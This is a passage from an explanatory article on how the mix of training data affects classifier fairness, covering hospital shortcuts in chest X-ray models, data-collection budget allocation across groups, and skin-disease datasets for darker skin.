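A developer can also correct the death rate after training. Tan and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each risk score with the death rate among held-out patients with similar scores, without changing the patients' order except to create ties. They fitted the correction on 200 held-out records and compared the effect of the best, median and worst source for each group. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points:

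| Source added | Black | Black, recalibrated | Other | Other, recalibrated | White | White, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +8.7 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 | −3.4 | −13.0 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that combining careful data selection with recalibration works best and also improves the worst cases. The table fully supports this only for White patients. Recalibration made the worst case worse for Black patients and much worse for the "Other" group, probably because most of the 200 held-out records came from White patients, so the correction fitted them best.

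The team also argues that choosing the right source matters more than recalibrating. But they compare the best source without recalibration to the worst source with it, which favours the choice of source. The comparison also assumes that the developer can identify the best source in advance, and none of the simple rules they tested could do that reliably.

### How a hospital becomes the shortcut

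Adding another hospital's data can also create a spurious correlation that neither hospital's data contained. The networks described at the start, which used metal tokens on X-rays to detect pneumonia, came from such an experiment. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did.

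Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the combined test set. But its AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, about the same as networks trained on each hospital separately (0.802 and 0.750). Most of the apparent gain came from telling the hospitals apart. Another network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays.

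Zech and colleagues then built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of all patients had pneumonia. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals, and tested the networks on data from both hospitals and from a third source, in Indiana.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
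|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the networks scored higher on X-rays from the hospitals they were trained on and lower on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. The same problem can arise within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used different makes of scanner and had different pneumonia rates, and a network could tell their X-rays apart every time.

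In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how often merging datasets does harm. They used four public collections of chest X-rays and nine labels, such as pneumonia and edema (fluid in the lungs). For each label, they trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second. They then tested both networks on four groups, made up of patients with and without the disease from each source.

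Edema shows how the shortcut forms. It appears in 26.0% of the X-rays in the CheXpert collection and 1.2% of those in PadChest. Within either collection, all images share one source, so the source can't predict the disease. Once the two are merged, about 98% of the edema cases come from CheXpert. The odds of edema are 28 times as high for a CheXpert image as for a PadChest one, so a network that uses the source needs far stronger signs of disease to predict edema in a PadChest patient. The anti-stereotypical examples are the PadChest patients with edema and the CheXpert patients without it.

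Networks can easily find the clue. One trained on an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of each X-ray identified which of the four collections the image came from 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

In 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), adding the second source lowered worst-group accuracy, even though the test included patients from that source. When Compton and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed, the share of comparisons with lower worst-group accuracy rose to 51%. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for patients the shortcut labels correctly and fell for patients it mislabels, as would happen if the network had learned the shortcut.

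The harm was usually greatest when the disease was much rarer in the added source. Additional data nearly always helped networks detect an enlarged heart, which is easier to detect than pneumonia, but it often hurt their detection of pneumonia. But the median worst-group accuracy was only 36% for an enlarged heart and 16% for pneumonia, so these networks failed badly on some group with or without the extra data.

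### Balancing the merged data

Compton and colleagues tried to break the link by dropping images, mostly of healthy patients, from the source with the lower disease rate until the rates matched. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where merging had hurt, but the balanced pair beat a single source in only 33 of those. Where merging had helped, balancing made things worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it threw away data. Adding a balanced second source lowered worst-group accuracy in about a fifth of the comparisons, versus 43% without balancing.

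Matching disease rates by dropping images can discard most of a dataset. Pneumonia appears in 1.3% of the 113,000 NIH images and 6.8% of those in MIMIC, the largest collection, so matching the rates this way means dropping about 91,000 NIH images. Targeted collection could instead match them by adding about 6,700 X-rays of NIH patients with pneumonia, but at NIH's own rate, finding that many would mean searching about 510,000 more X-rays. Compton and colleagues did not test targeted collection or weighting.

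Whether to remove the link between hospital and disease depends on where the classifier will be used. If the two hospitals' disease rates are real and stable, knowing the hospital improves predictions on average, just as group membership did in Ionescu and colleagues' simulation. But relying on the link makes predictions worse for sick patients at the hospital where the disease is rare, and at hospitals that were not in the training data.

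### Results at new hospitals

Training on several sources looks better when the aim is to serve a hospital that supplied no data. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) combined four intensive care databases from the US, the Netherlands and Switzerland, with 334,812 stays, to predict death, kidney injury and sepsis. Models trained on one database lost up to 0.21 in AUC on another. Models trained on three databases and tested on the fourth did roughly as well as the best single-source model for that hospital, and a developer could not have known beforehand which single-source model that would be.

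*Embracing cohort heterogeneity in clinical machine learning development* also reports that models trained on several groups of patients can do significantly better in new settings than models trained on the same amount of data from a single group. This doesn't contradict Compton and colleagues' result, because they measured performance on the worst group at hospitals the network had already seen. Patterns peculiar to one hospital, such as the tests its doctors order when they suspect sepsis, are less reliable predictors when the training data include hospitals with other routines.

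Rockenschaub and colleagues found that the combined models often overestimated risk, so a new hospital would still need some of its own records to recalibrate them. Death rates in the four databases ranged from 5.5% to 15.8%. The team also tried five training methods designed to make models transfer better, including group DRO. None consistently beat standard training on the combined data. Group DRO was significantly better in 2 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse.

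## How to divide a collection budget between groups

A developer who can collect new examples from the population that the classifier will serve avoids the problem of mismatched hospitals, but still has to choose whom to collect from. Suppose the budget covers n examples. Matching the population's proportions leaves small groups with few examples, while taking the same number from each group leaves fewer examples from the groups the classifier will be used on most often. Chen and colleagues' learning curve is a starting point for choosing the split, but it assumes that a group's error depends only on that group's own examples.

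### A formula for each group's error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, add the effect of everyone else's examples. They model the error for group g as

error ≈ σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total.

- σ² n_g^(−p) is the part of the error that only the group's own examples can reduce. If p = 0.5, four times as many examples halve it.
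- τ² n^(−q) is the part that examples from any group reduce. Photographs of male doctors help a classifier learn what a stethoscope looks like, and that helps it recognise female doctors too.
- δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

The constants σ, τ and δ can differ between groups, and the formula applies only once a group has some minimum number of examples.

Suppose group A is 10% of the population, group B is 90%, and the developer can collect 10,000 examples. Both groups have σ² = 2, τ² = 1, p = q = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. The shared term is 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Adding δ gives 0.06, so neither group's error can fall below 6%, however the developer splits the budget.

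| Examples from A and B | Error for A | Error for B | Average over the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 9,000 (population shares) | 12.3% | 8.1% | 8.53% |
| 1,877 and 8,123 | 10.6% | 8.2% | 8.46% |
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.83% |

The middle row has the lowest average error of any split. Rolf and colleagues prove that the best split for the average gives each group a share proportional to

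(γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

where γ_g is the group's share of the population. In the example, this is 0.1^(2/3) ≈ 0.215 for A and 0.9^(2/3) ≈ 0.932 for B, which gives A 18.8% of the examples. So even a developer who cares only about average error should nearly double A's share. A's curve is still steep at 1,000 examples, while B's is almost flat at 9,000. If A were also harder to learn, with a larger σ, its best share would be larger still.

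The equal split gives the lowest worst-group error here because both groups have the same constants. Compared with splitting the budget in the population's proportions, it cuts A's error by 3.5 points and raises the average error by only 0.3 points.

### Sampling compared with weighting

A developer could instead keep the population's proportions and give A's examples more weight. Rolf and colleagues explain why this is usually worse. A group's influence on a weighted average is its share of the examples times their weight. Different combinations of shares and weights can therefore estimate the same loss on average, but the estimates vary by different amounts from sample to sample:

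variance ∝ Σ (influence of g)² × V_g / (share of g)

V_g measures how much the loss varies within group g. When two groups have equal influence and V_g is 1 for both, an equal split gives 0.25/0.5 + 0.25/0.5 = 1. The weighted staff photographs give about 5.26, the same factor by which their effective sample size fell, from 1,000 to 190.

Rolf and colleagues prove that for almost any combination of shares and weights, another combination estimates the same objective from the same number of examples with less variance. The best share for a group is proportional to its influence times the standard deviation of its loss. If groups A and B have equal influence but the standard deviation is twice as large in A, the best sample takes two-thirds of its examples from A and gives each one half the weight of an example from B. The variance is then 2.25, compared with 2.5 for an equal split without weights.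 A little weighting is therefore still useful, but only for small adjustments to a well-chosen sample. Survey designers have used similar reasoning since at least Neyman's work of 1934.

The proof describes how precisely a dataset measures the loss of one fixed classifier. Training changes the classifier, so an experiment is needed to find out how much a good division of the budget between groups helps in practice.

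### Group shares against weighting and group DRO

Rolf and colleagues ran that experiment on five datasets. They kept each training set's size fixed, varied one group's share from 0% to 100%, and compared standard training with weighting and, for images, with group DRO.

In one dataset, the classifier had to decide whether the subject of a photograph moves by air or by land, and the groups were animals and vehicles. The average loss over the population rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. In a dataset of skin lesions, it rose when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20%. At other shares, the average loss hardly changed, but the loss for each group often changed considerably. A developer can therefore choose shares that help the group with the highest loss without raising the average loss much.

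Group DRO reduced the groups' losses more than weighting did on both image datasets. Weighting had little effect on random forests (models that combine many decision trees) trained on census data and online course records, and it made a simpler model of book ratings worse. Both methods helped most when one group had a tiny share of the training set, and their advantage over standard training shrank when the shares were well chosen. Rolf and colleagues conclude that these methods help partly by making up for a poor allocation.

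The fitted values can differ greatly between groups. For the animals and vehicles, the exponents p were 0.47 and 0.54, and the shared term was close to zero, so photographs of cars did little to improve the classification of birds. For reviews of history books, p was only 0.07 and q was 0.37, so the total number of reviews matters more than their genre. Four times as many history reviews would reduce the group's own term by about 10%, whereas four times as many reviews of any kind would reduce the shared term by about 40%.

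Adding images can make a classifier worse. The formula doesn't allow for this, because none of its terms rises as n grows. Of the 16,965 skin-lesion images in the full training set, 7,401 came from a single study, SONIC, in which every lesion was benign and coloured dots made the images easy to identify. When Rolf and colleagues left SONIC out, the AUC on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905. A classifier trained on SONIC could learn to treat the dots as a sign of a harmless lesion. In the same way, another thousand photographs of male doctors would increase n for the hospital's classifier, but they would also strengthen the link between "man" and "doctor" and make the classifier less accurate on female doctors.

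### Using a first sample to plan the rest

The formula's constants have to be estimated by training models on real data, so Rolf and colleagues estimated them from a small first sample. They drew 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books, fitted the formula, and used it to choose how to split a new training set of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews so that the predicted loss on the worse genre was lowest. At every size, this split gave a lower average worst-genre loss than an equal split or one matching the population's proportions, and it did not raise the overall loss.

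However, the recommendations varied widely across ten different first samples. The recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% when the new set had 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% when it had 40,000. A first sample of 5,000 is a poor guide to collecting a set eight times its size, and Rolf and colleagues advise treating the estimate as one of many considerations.

Tae and Whang (2021), in *Slice Tuner*, describe a system that avoids predicting so far ahead by buying in batches. It works in three steps:

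1. It trains models on random subsets of increasing size, measures each group's loss on held-out examples, and fits a curve of the form loss = b n^(−a) to each group.
2. It decides how many examples d_g to buy from each group by solving

   minimise Σ L_g + λ Σ max(0, L_g / A − 1), subject to Σ C_g d_g = B

   where L_g = b_g (n_g + d_g)^(−a_g) is the group's predicted loss after the purchase, A is the average loss, C_g is the price of an example and B is the budget. The constant λ sets the penalty for leaving a group above the average loss.
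3. It buys all or part of the planned amount, fits the curves again, and repeats until the money runs out.

The size of each batch depends on a limit on how fast the groups' sizes may diverge. Suppose two groups have 10 examples each, and the plan is to buy 10 more for one and 40 more for the other, which would make the second group 2.5 times the size of the first. If the limit allows a ratio of 2, the system buys 5 and 20 instead, then recalculates the plan.

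The curves need refitting because adding examples from one group changes the loss for others. When Tae and Whang added photographs of White men to a set of faces, the loss rose for most other groups but fell for White women. When the system collected 6,000 new photographs of clothing, the loss was 0.302 if it refitted the curves along the way and 0.327 if it collected them all at once.

In the main comparison, the groups start at the same size and the developer collects 3,000 more examples, or 300 for the census data. The gap is the average difference between a group's loss and the overall loss.

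| Data | Loss: before | Loss: equal purchases | Loss: Slice Tuner | Gap: before | Gap: equal purchases | Gap: Slice Tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.472 | 0.355 | 0.341 | 0.283 | 0.230 | 0.173 |
| Clothing and digits | 0.301 | 0.240 | 0.235 | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.147 |
| Faces | 0.562 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Census records | 0.263 | 0.257 | 0.253 | 0.103 | 0.099 | 0.094 |

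Most of Slice Tuner's benefit is in fairness. For clothing, its loss was 4% lower than with equal purchases, and its fairness gap was 25% smaller. On the mixture of clothing and digits, equal purchases needed 15% to 100% more money to reach the same loss. Tae and Whang did not test buying in proportion to the existing data, because that preserves any imbalance. The groups here start at the same size, though, so equal purchases are also proportional.

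Examples from some groups can also cost more to collect than examples from others. Tae and Whang paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk 4 cents for each face they found online. Finding a photograph of an Indian woman took 105 seconds on average, compared with 68 seconds for a Black man, so Tae and Whang counted it as 1.5 times as expensive.

How well the method works depends on how the groups are defined. In the clothing test, each group is a type of garment, so the system buys more images of the garments that are hard to classify, which doesn't target a shortcut. If the hospital defined its groups as men and women and bought more photographs of women, about 95% of the new ones would show nurses. To break the link between job and sex, the groups have to combine the two.

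### Some groups gain nothing from more of their own data

Both methods assume that a group benefits from more of its own examples. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested this on chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments. They first trained a network on a random part of each dataset, then continued training on fixed-size sets in which one group's share went from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy.

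The table shows how many points of accuracy a group gained as its share rose from 0% to 100%, averaged over the two groups that each attribute defines. Alloula and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases. The random splits show how large a difference can arise by chance.

| Chest X-rays | Gain | Skin lesions | Gain | Online comments | Gain |
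|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front or side view | 3.4 | Source of the image | 12.9 | Mentions sexual orientation | 9.4 |
| Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | Place on the body | 8.2 | Mentions race | 3.7 |
| Age | 0.9 | Sex | 5.8 | Mentions religion | 3.1 |
| Gender | 0.4 | Age | 4.9 | Mentions gender | 2.3 |
| Race | −0.3 | | | Year of the comment | 1.3 |
| Random split | 0.0 | Random split | −1.0 | Random split | 0.8 |

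On the chest X-rays, a network trained only on men at this stage detected fluid around the lungs in women about as well as one trained only on women. Money spent on balancing gender there would have achieved almost nothing. In the comments, the largest gain was for those that mention sexual orientation, where Jigsaw's researchers had found some of the strongest imbalances.

Alloula and colleagues also tried to fit Rolf and colleagues' formula to the X-ray results, but the estimates were too uncertain to be useful. For one gender, the estimate of τ was 3,137, with a standard deviation of 13,746. They suggest that such a curve is hard to fit when a group doesn't improve at all.

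None of three group properties predicted the gains on all three datasets: how rare the group was in the first stage of training, how accurate the network initially was on it, and how uneven its mix of labels was. Initial accuracy predicted the gains very well on the comments, where groups with lower accuracy gained more (the correlation was 0.93), but not at all on the skin lesions.

### Measuring how far apart the groups are

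Alloula and colleagues' own predictor is the distance between groups inside the pretrained network. They run held-out examples through the network and record the internal features that feed its final layer. For each feature, they compare the two groups' values among examples with the same label:

distance = ½ Σ |p_b − q_b|

Here the range of values is divided into 50 intervals, and p_b and q_b are the fractions of the two groups that fall in interval b. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap, and the researchers average it over all the features. If X-rays of men and women with fluid around the lungs produce nearly the same features, the final layer can learn the same rule from either group.

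They also prove a limit on how much the shares can matter. Take two classifiers that use the same features but learned their final layers from sets with different group shares. If the distance between the groups is at most ε, a group's accuracy can differ between the two classifiers by at most

2ε + (difference in overall accuracy)

With ε = 0.05 and a 1-point difference in overall accuracy, the limit is 11 points, which is loose because most of the real effects are smaller. The proof also concerns the distance between the complete sets of features, and the average over single features can only underestimate that distance. On the skin lesions, the limit was above 50 points because the test set was so small that even randomly chosen groups seemed far apart.

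The evidence from experiments is stronger. When Alloula and colleagues trained the whole network, the correlation between distance and sensitivity to group shares ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 across the datasets, but each correlation was calculated from only 5 to 11 attributes. In another test, on the X-rays, they penalised the network for keeping groups apart, which reduced the distance by 13%. As expected, the average gain from a larger share fell from 1 point to zero, but overall accuracy also fell from 79.4% to 73.7%.

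The most practical test used two general radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images. In both, the distances were largest for attributes of the image, such as view or scanner type, followed by age, ethnicity and gender, so Alloula and colleagues predicted that balancing the image attributes would help most. Balancing by view or scanner raised average group accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. A developer could measure these distances on existing images before paying for new ones.

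The effects were often modest, and most were 2 points or less when only the final layer was retrained. Because the budget was fixed, every example added to one group replaced one from the other. The study doesn't show what a larger budget would achieve. Alloula and colleagues warn that developers could misuse the results to avoid collecting data from marginalised groups. A network insensitive to the share of White patients might still be sensitive to the shares of more specific ethnic groups.

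Few of the attributes were spuriously correlated with the label in the sense used here. Fluid in the lungs looks different from the front and from the side, so a classifier needs to learn both views. Where a spurious correlation existed, the experiment changed the group's share of the data but did not try to weaken the correlation. For example, adding comments that mention sexual orientation while keeping the same proportion toxic would still leave "gay" as a sign of abuse.

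### More examples or more varied ones

New data can also fail to help because they repeat the correlation in the old data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for methods that compare several sources of data, such as hospitals, and look for features whose link with the label is the same in all of them. These methods can detect a shortcut only if its link with the label differs between sources.

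In a simplified linear model, they show that the number of examples needed from each source grows in proportion to

k(d − k) / (E γ²)

where d is the number of features, k is the number of dimensions that carry the true signal, E is the number of sources, and γ measures how much the shortcut differs between sources. Halving γ quadruples the number of examples needed. If γ is zero, no amount of data is enough. For the staff photographs, a hundred hospitals where 95% of the doctors are men would therefore be less useful to these methods than two hospitals with very different proportions.

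Zhou and colleagues advise measuring how much the sources vary before collecting more examples. For each learned feature, the developer calculates its correlation with the label in each source and subtracts the lowest value from the highest. The median of these differences over all features measures the variety. If it is small, they recommend finding more varied sources rather than collecting more examples from similar ones. In their tests, the median ranged from 0.12 to 0.22 on strongly skewed data and from 0.38 to 0.45 on more varied data. It can miss a shortcut that affects fewer than half of the features, so a low value doesn't prove that the sources are alike.

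Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data by measuring the share of true features a method found. Increasing variety (γ) from 0.1 to 0.6 raised this share from 20% to 100%, and increasing the number of examples from 200 to 2,000 raised it from 70% to 100%. The gain from variety was larger partly because it started from a lower share.

They also compared skewed and less skewed versions of two familiar image benchmarks:

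| Worst-group accuracy | Skewed data | Less skewed data |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard training | 68% | 84% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 79% | 87% |
| CelebA, standard training | 76% | 89% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 85% | 91% |

The less skewed versions removed the overall link between the shortcut and the label, so these results are better evidence about breaking a correlation than about variety between sources. They also suggest that better data can help more than a better training method. Standard training on the less skewed data beat group DRO on the skewed data by 5 points on Waterbirds and 4 on CelebA, though the two approaches were about equal in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds.

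As with the intensive care records, seeking variety suits a classifier that has to work in new places. For a classifier used in one known hospital, Shen and colleagues' advice to add records from similar hospitals still applies.

### How weighting can raise missed cases in a small group

Breaking a spurious correlation requires changing the mix of labels within a group as well as the group's share of the data. Jigsaw's researchers did this by adding only harmless sentences, and Zhang and colleagues did it with weights. If the correlation was real, the change makes predictions worse for someone, and in simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, a small group bears most of that decline.

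The extra missed cases described earlier were in a group that made up 20% of patients, where weighting raised the miss rate from 30.7% to 36.8%. The gap between the two groups' miss rates narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from more missed cases in the smaller group and only a quarter from fewer in the larger one, so the narrower gap is a misleading sign of improved fairness.

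The harm arises because the weights pull each group's predicted risk towards the overall rate. For a logistic regression that includes group membership, the shift in the log-odds is

ln(r / (1 − r)) − ln(r_g / (1 − r_g))

where r is the overall rate and r_g is the group's rate. The smaller group's rate is 13.5% and the larger group's is 10%, so r is 10.7% and the shift for the smaller group is about −0.26. This multiplies the odds by 0.77. A patient with a true risk of 55% gets a predicted risk of 48%, and a classifier with a threshold of 50% misses the case.

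A large group is harmed less because it mostly determines the overall rate. In one case, the larger group made up 80% of patients and had a rate of 10%, against 7% for the rest. Its shift was only −0.07, so the same patient would get a predicted risk of 53% and stay above the threshold. The group's miss rate rose by 2.0 points, compared with 6.1 for the small group.

Ionescu and colleagues repeated the simulation with six types of classifier, and weighting raised the small group's miss rate by 3.9 to 6.2 points in all of them. With a decision tree, the two groups' miss rates were almost equal before weighting and 4.3 points apart after it.

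If a developer collects examples until both groups have the same rate of the condition, a large enough training set has the same mix as the weighted one and should cause the same shift. Collecting more examples from the small group at its natural rate does not cause this shift, because the group's rate stays at 13.5%. This is safer when the difference between groups is real, but it leaves a spurious correlation in place.

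The developer therefore has to know whether the recorded rates are right. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, which doctors may record less often in women from ethnic minorities because fewer of these women are screened. Their recorded rate would then be too low, and weighting would raise their predicted risk, which may correct part of the error.

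## Skin disease on darker skin: collected photographs and generated ones

Postpartum depression can easily go unrecorded, but a pathologist can determine whether a skin growth is cancerous by examining a tissue sample (a biopsy), so developers can check the labels that a classifier learns from. The available images, however, mostly show light skin. The review *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* reports that two widely used public archives under-represent people with Fitzpatrick skin types IV to VI, the darker half of the scale. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pooled earlier results and found that AUC, here a measure of how well a classifier ranks cancers above harmless growths, was 0.07 lower on darker skin.

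A shortage of images of dark skin can also create a shortcut. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues point out in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024) that if most melanomas in a training set appear on light skin, a classifier could learn to recognise the skin tone instead of the disease. The anti-stereotypical examples are then melanomas on dark skin.

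### 656 growths with a biopsy

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, report that no public benchmark contained biopsy-proven cancers on dark skin. They built one, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), from existing photographs in the records of Stanford's clinics. Staff there photograph, from about 15 centimetres away and usually with a smartphone, every growth they biopsy.

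The team searched records from 2010 to 2020 for biopsied patients who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or Latino. For each growth on dark skin (types V and VI), they looked for one on light skin (types I and II) with the same diagnosis, in a patient of the same sex and similar age, from the same three-year period. When no exact match existed, they chose a similar diagnosis and kept the proportion of cancers the same. This gave 207 images of dark skin, including 48 cancers, and 208 of light skin, including 49. Another 241 unmatched images show types III and IV.

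Most of the work on DDI was checking. Two dermatologists determined each patient's skin type, a dermatologist and a skin pathologist classified the diagnoses, and four dermatologists checked that nobody could be identified. Stanford Medicine's *Training physicians and algorithms in dermatology diversity* (2022) reports that the wider database behind DDI took years to build.

The team then tested three existing classifiers. ModelDerm, which is available online, was trained on white and Asian patients. DeepDerm is the team's reconstruction of a well-known 2017 classifier, and HAM 10000 is named after the public archive it was trained on. These last two were trained mostly on white patients. The cancer counts below are calculated from the published detection rates.

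| Classifier | AUC on its original test | AUC, light skin | AUC, dark skin | Cancers found, light skin | Cancers found, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 20 of 49 | 6 of 48 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 34 of 49 | 11 of 48 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | very few | very few |

A simple shortcut cannot explain all of this. A classifier that lowered its cancer score by a fixed amount for everyone with dark skin would miss more of their cancers, but it would still rank their growths in the same order, so its AUC among them would not fall. DeepDerm ranked these growths no better than chance (AUC 0.50), so it had probably not learned what cancer looks like on dark skin.

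The AUC figures are imprecise because each group has fewer than 50 cancers. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou et al., 2021), an earlier report on the same images, gives 95% confidence intervals that overlap between light and dark skin for all three classifiers. For DeepDerm they are 0.50 to 0.71 on light skin and 0.41 to 0.58 on dark skin. The differences in cancers found are much clearer, and are statistically significant for ModelDerm and DeepDerm.

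Dermatologists also missed more cancers on dark skin. When three of them judged the cases from the photographs alone, their majority vote caught 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% on dark skin. Many training sets use labels that dermatologists assigned from photographs alone. Adding more photographs of dark skin labeled this way would teach a classifier to repeat the dermatologists' mistakes, which is why it matters that labels are confirmed by biopsy.

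### Fine-tuning on the new images

Daneshjou and colleagues next fine-tuned DeepDerm and HAM 10000, the two classifiers whose internal numbers they had, on DDI images.

| Classifier | Light skin: before | Light skin: after | Dark skin: before | Dark skin: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Fine-tuning on DDI closed the gap in AUC between light and dark skin, and raised the AUC for light skin too. DDI has only 656 images, about 7% as many as the 10,015 in HAM 10000. After fine-tuning, both classifiers did at least as well as the dermatologists, although neither reached the AUC it had on its original test.

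Some of the gain came from learning what this clinic's photographs and diagnoses look like, which also helped on light skin. DeepDerm improved by 0.11 on light skin and 0.24 on dark skin, so this familiarity might account for nearly half of its gain on dark skin. HAM 10000 improved by 0.02 on light skin and 0.20 on dark skin, so a much larger share of its gain on dark skin could come from the dark-skin images.

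The test images also came from the same clinics as the fine-tuning images. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that removing demographic shortcuts narrowed the gaps between groups in the setting where a model was trained, but the improvement did not transfer to new settings. A clinic elsewhere would therefore need to repeat the test on its own patients.

In the 2021 report, the team also tried to close the gap without new images. They retrained DeepDerm with group DRO and with two methods that push a network to represent different data sources alike (CORAL and CDANN). On dark skin the AUC was 0.50 with standard training, 0.50 with group DRO, 0.45 with CORAL and 0.48 with CDANN. Daneshjou and colleagues conclude that the fault lay in the data. However, the training images had no skin-type labels, so the groups were combinations of data source and diagnosis.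 The methods had no direct information about which images showed dark skin, and weighting by skin type might have done better.

### Skin tone or the mix of diseases?

Skin tone only partly explains why classifiers do badly in new places. When Daneshjou and colleagues left out uncommon diseases, AUC over all skin types rose from 0.65 to 0.74 for ModelDerm, from 0.56 to 0.64 for DeepDerm and from 0.67 to 0.71 for HAM 10000. On common diseases, ModelDerm's gap between light and dark skin disappeared, but the other two classifiers still did worse on dark skin.

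*Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* attributes most of the gap to differences in disease. The classifier's errors were associated with certain categories of condition and not with demographic factors. Its accuracy on one set of images rose from 71% to 79% when the researchers resampled the images to match the mix of conditions in its development data. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) likewise found only a small effect of skin tone in DDI and raises the question of whether the change in diseases matters more.

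These results are compatible. The team matched DDI's light-skin and dark-skin images by diagnosis, so the mix of diseases probably doesn't explain the gap in performance between them. But that mix can explain much of the fall from around 0.9 on the original tests to around 0.6 on DDI. Collecting photographs of common conditions on dark skin would address the gap between skin tones but could leave most of that fall unchanged.

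### Finding contributors through search advertisements

Clinic records include only people who reached a clinic. Google tried collecting images earlier, when people look up a rash on their phones. *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting dataset, the Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN), which has 10,408 images from 5,033 contributions.

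The researchers chose 3,000 search phrases, such as "hives on skin", and showed an advertisement to adults in the United States who searched for them on a phone. Over 251 days, the advertisement appeared 656,674 times and drew 90,445 clicks and 5,749 submissions. Only 118 submissions were spam or showed no skin condition. The team also removed 267 duplicates, as well as 331 submissions that raised safety concerns, such as images that might show children.

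Contributors consented online through a process that an ethics board had approved, after being told that the images would be public and that somebody might re-identify them. Workers then blanked out faces, tattoos and landmarks, and the team dropped any image that a reverse web search could find. The contributors' consent was much clearer than the consent IBM had for its Flickr photographs of faces.

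Dermatologists labelled the images afterwards. Three reviewed each of the first 750 submissions that came with personal details, and one reviewed each of the others. Each gave a list of possible diagnoses with a confidence score. They could suggest a diagnosis for 93% of the images that had three reviewers and full answers to ten questions, but for only 59% of those with one reviewer and no answers. None of these labels comes from a biopsy, and Ward and colleagues warn against treating them as clinical diagnoses.

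The search advertisements did not target any skin tone, and the result reflects that. Fitzpatrick17k, listed in the table, is a public collection of images from online atlases.

| Collection | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCIN, dermatologists' estimates | 47.8% | 46.4% | 5.8% |
| SCIN, contributors' own reports | 33.6% | 50.0% | 16.4% |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 57.2% | 32.6% | 10.2% |
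| DDI | 31.7% | 36.7% | 31.6% |

The two SCIN rows differ because only half of the contributors reported their own skin type, which they did by describing how their skin tans. The Monk scale has ten shades and distinguishes dark tones more finely, and its three darkest shades account for about 1% of SCIN.

Skin cancers are rare too, at 0.85% of the contributions that dermatologists could label. If skin type and diagnosis were independent, cancers on dark skin would make up about 0.058 × 0.0085, or 0.05%, of contributions. Collecting 48 of them, as many as DDI has, would take roughly 97,000 contributions, or about 13 years at SCIN's pace. Advertisements that target particular conditions or places could shorten this, and Ward and colleagues suggest targeted recruitment or a more global collection. SCIN is better suited to rashes and infections, which make up most of it and are often missing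 from clinical archives.

Ward and colleagues do not publish the cost of the advertising. Google's search advertisers typically pay by the click, and each usable contribution took about 18 clicks. If a click cost $1, a contribution of about two images would cost about $18, before paying the dermatologists. Ward and colleagues leave testing whether training on SCIN improves a classifier to later work.

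### Generating images for rare groups

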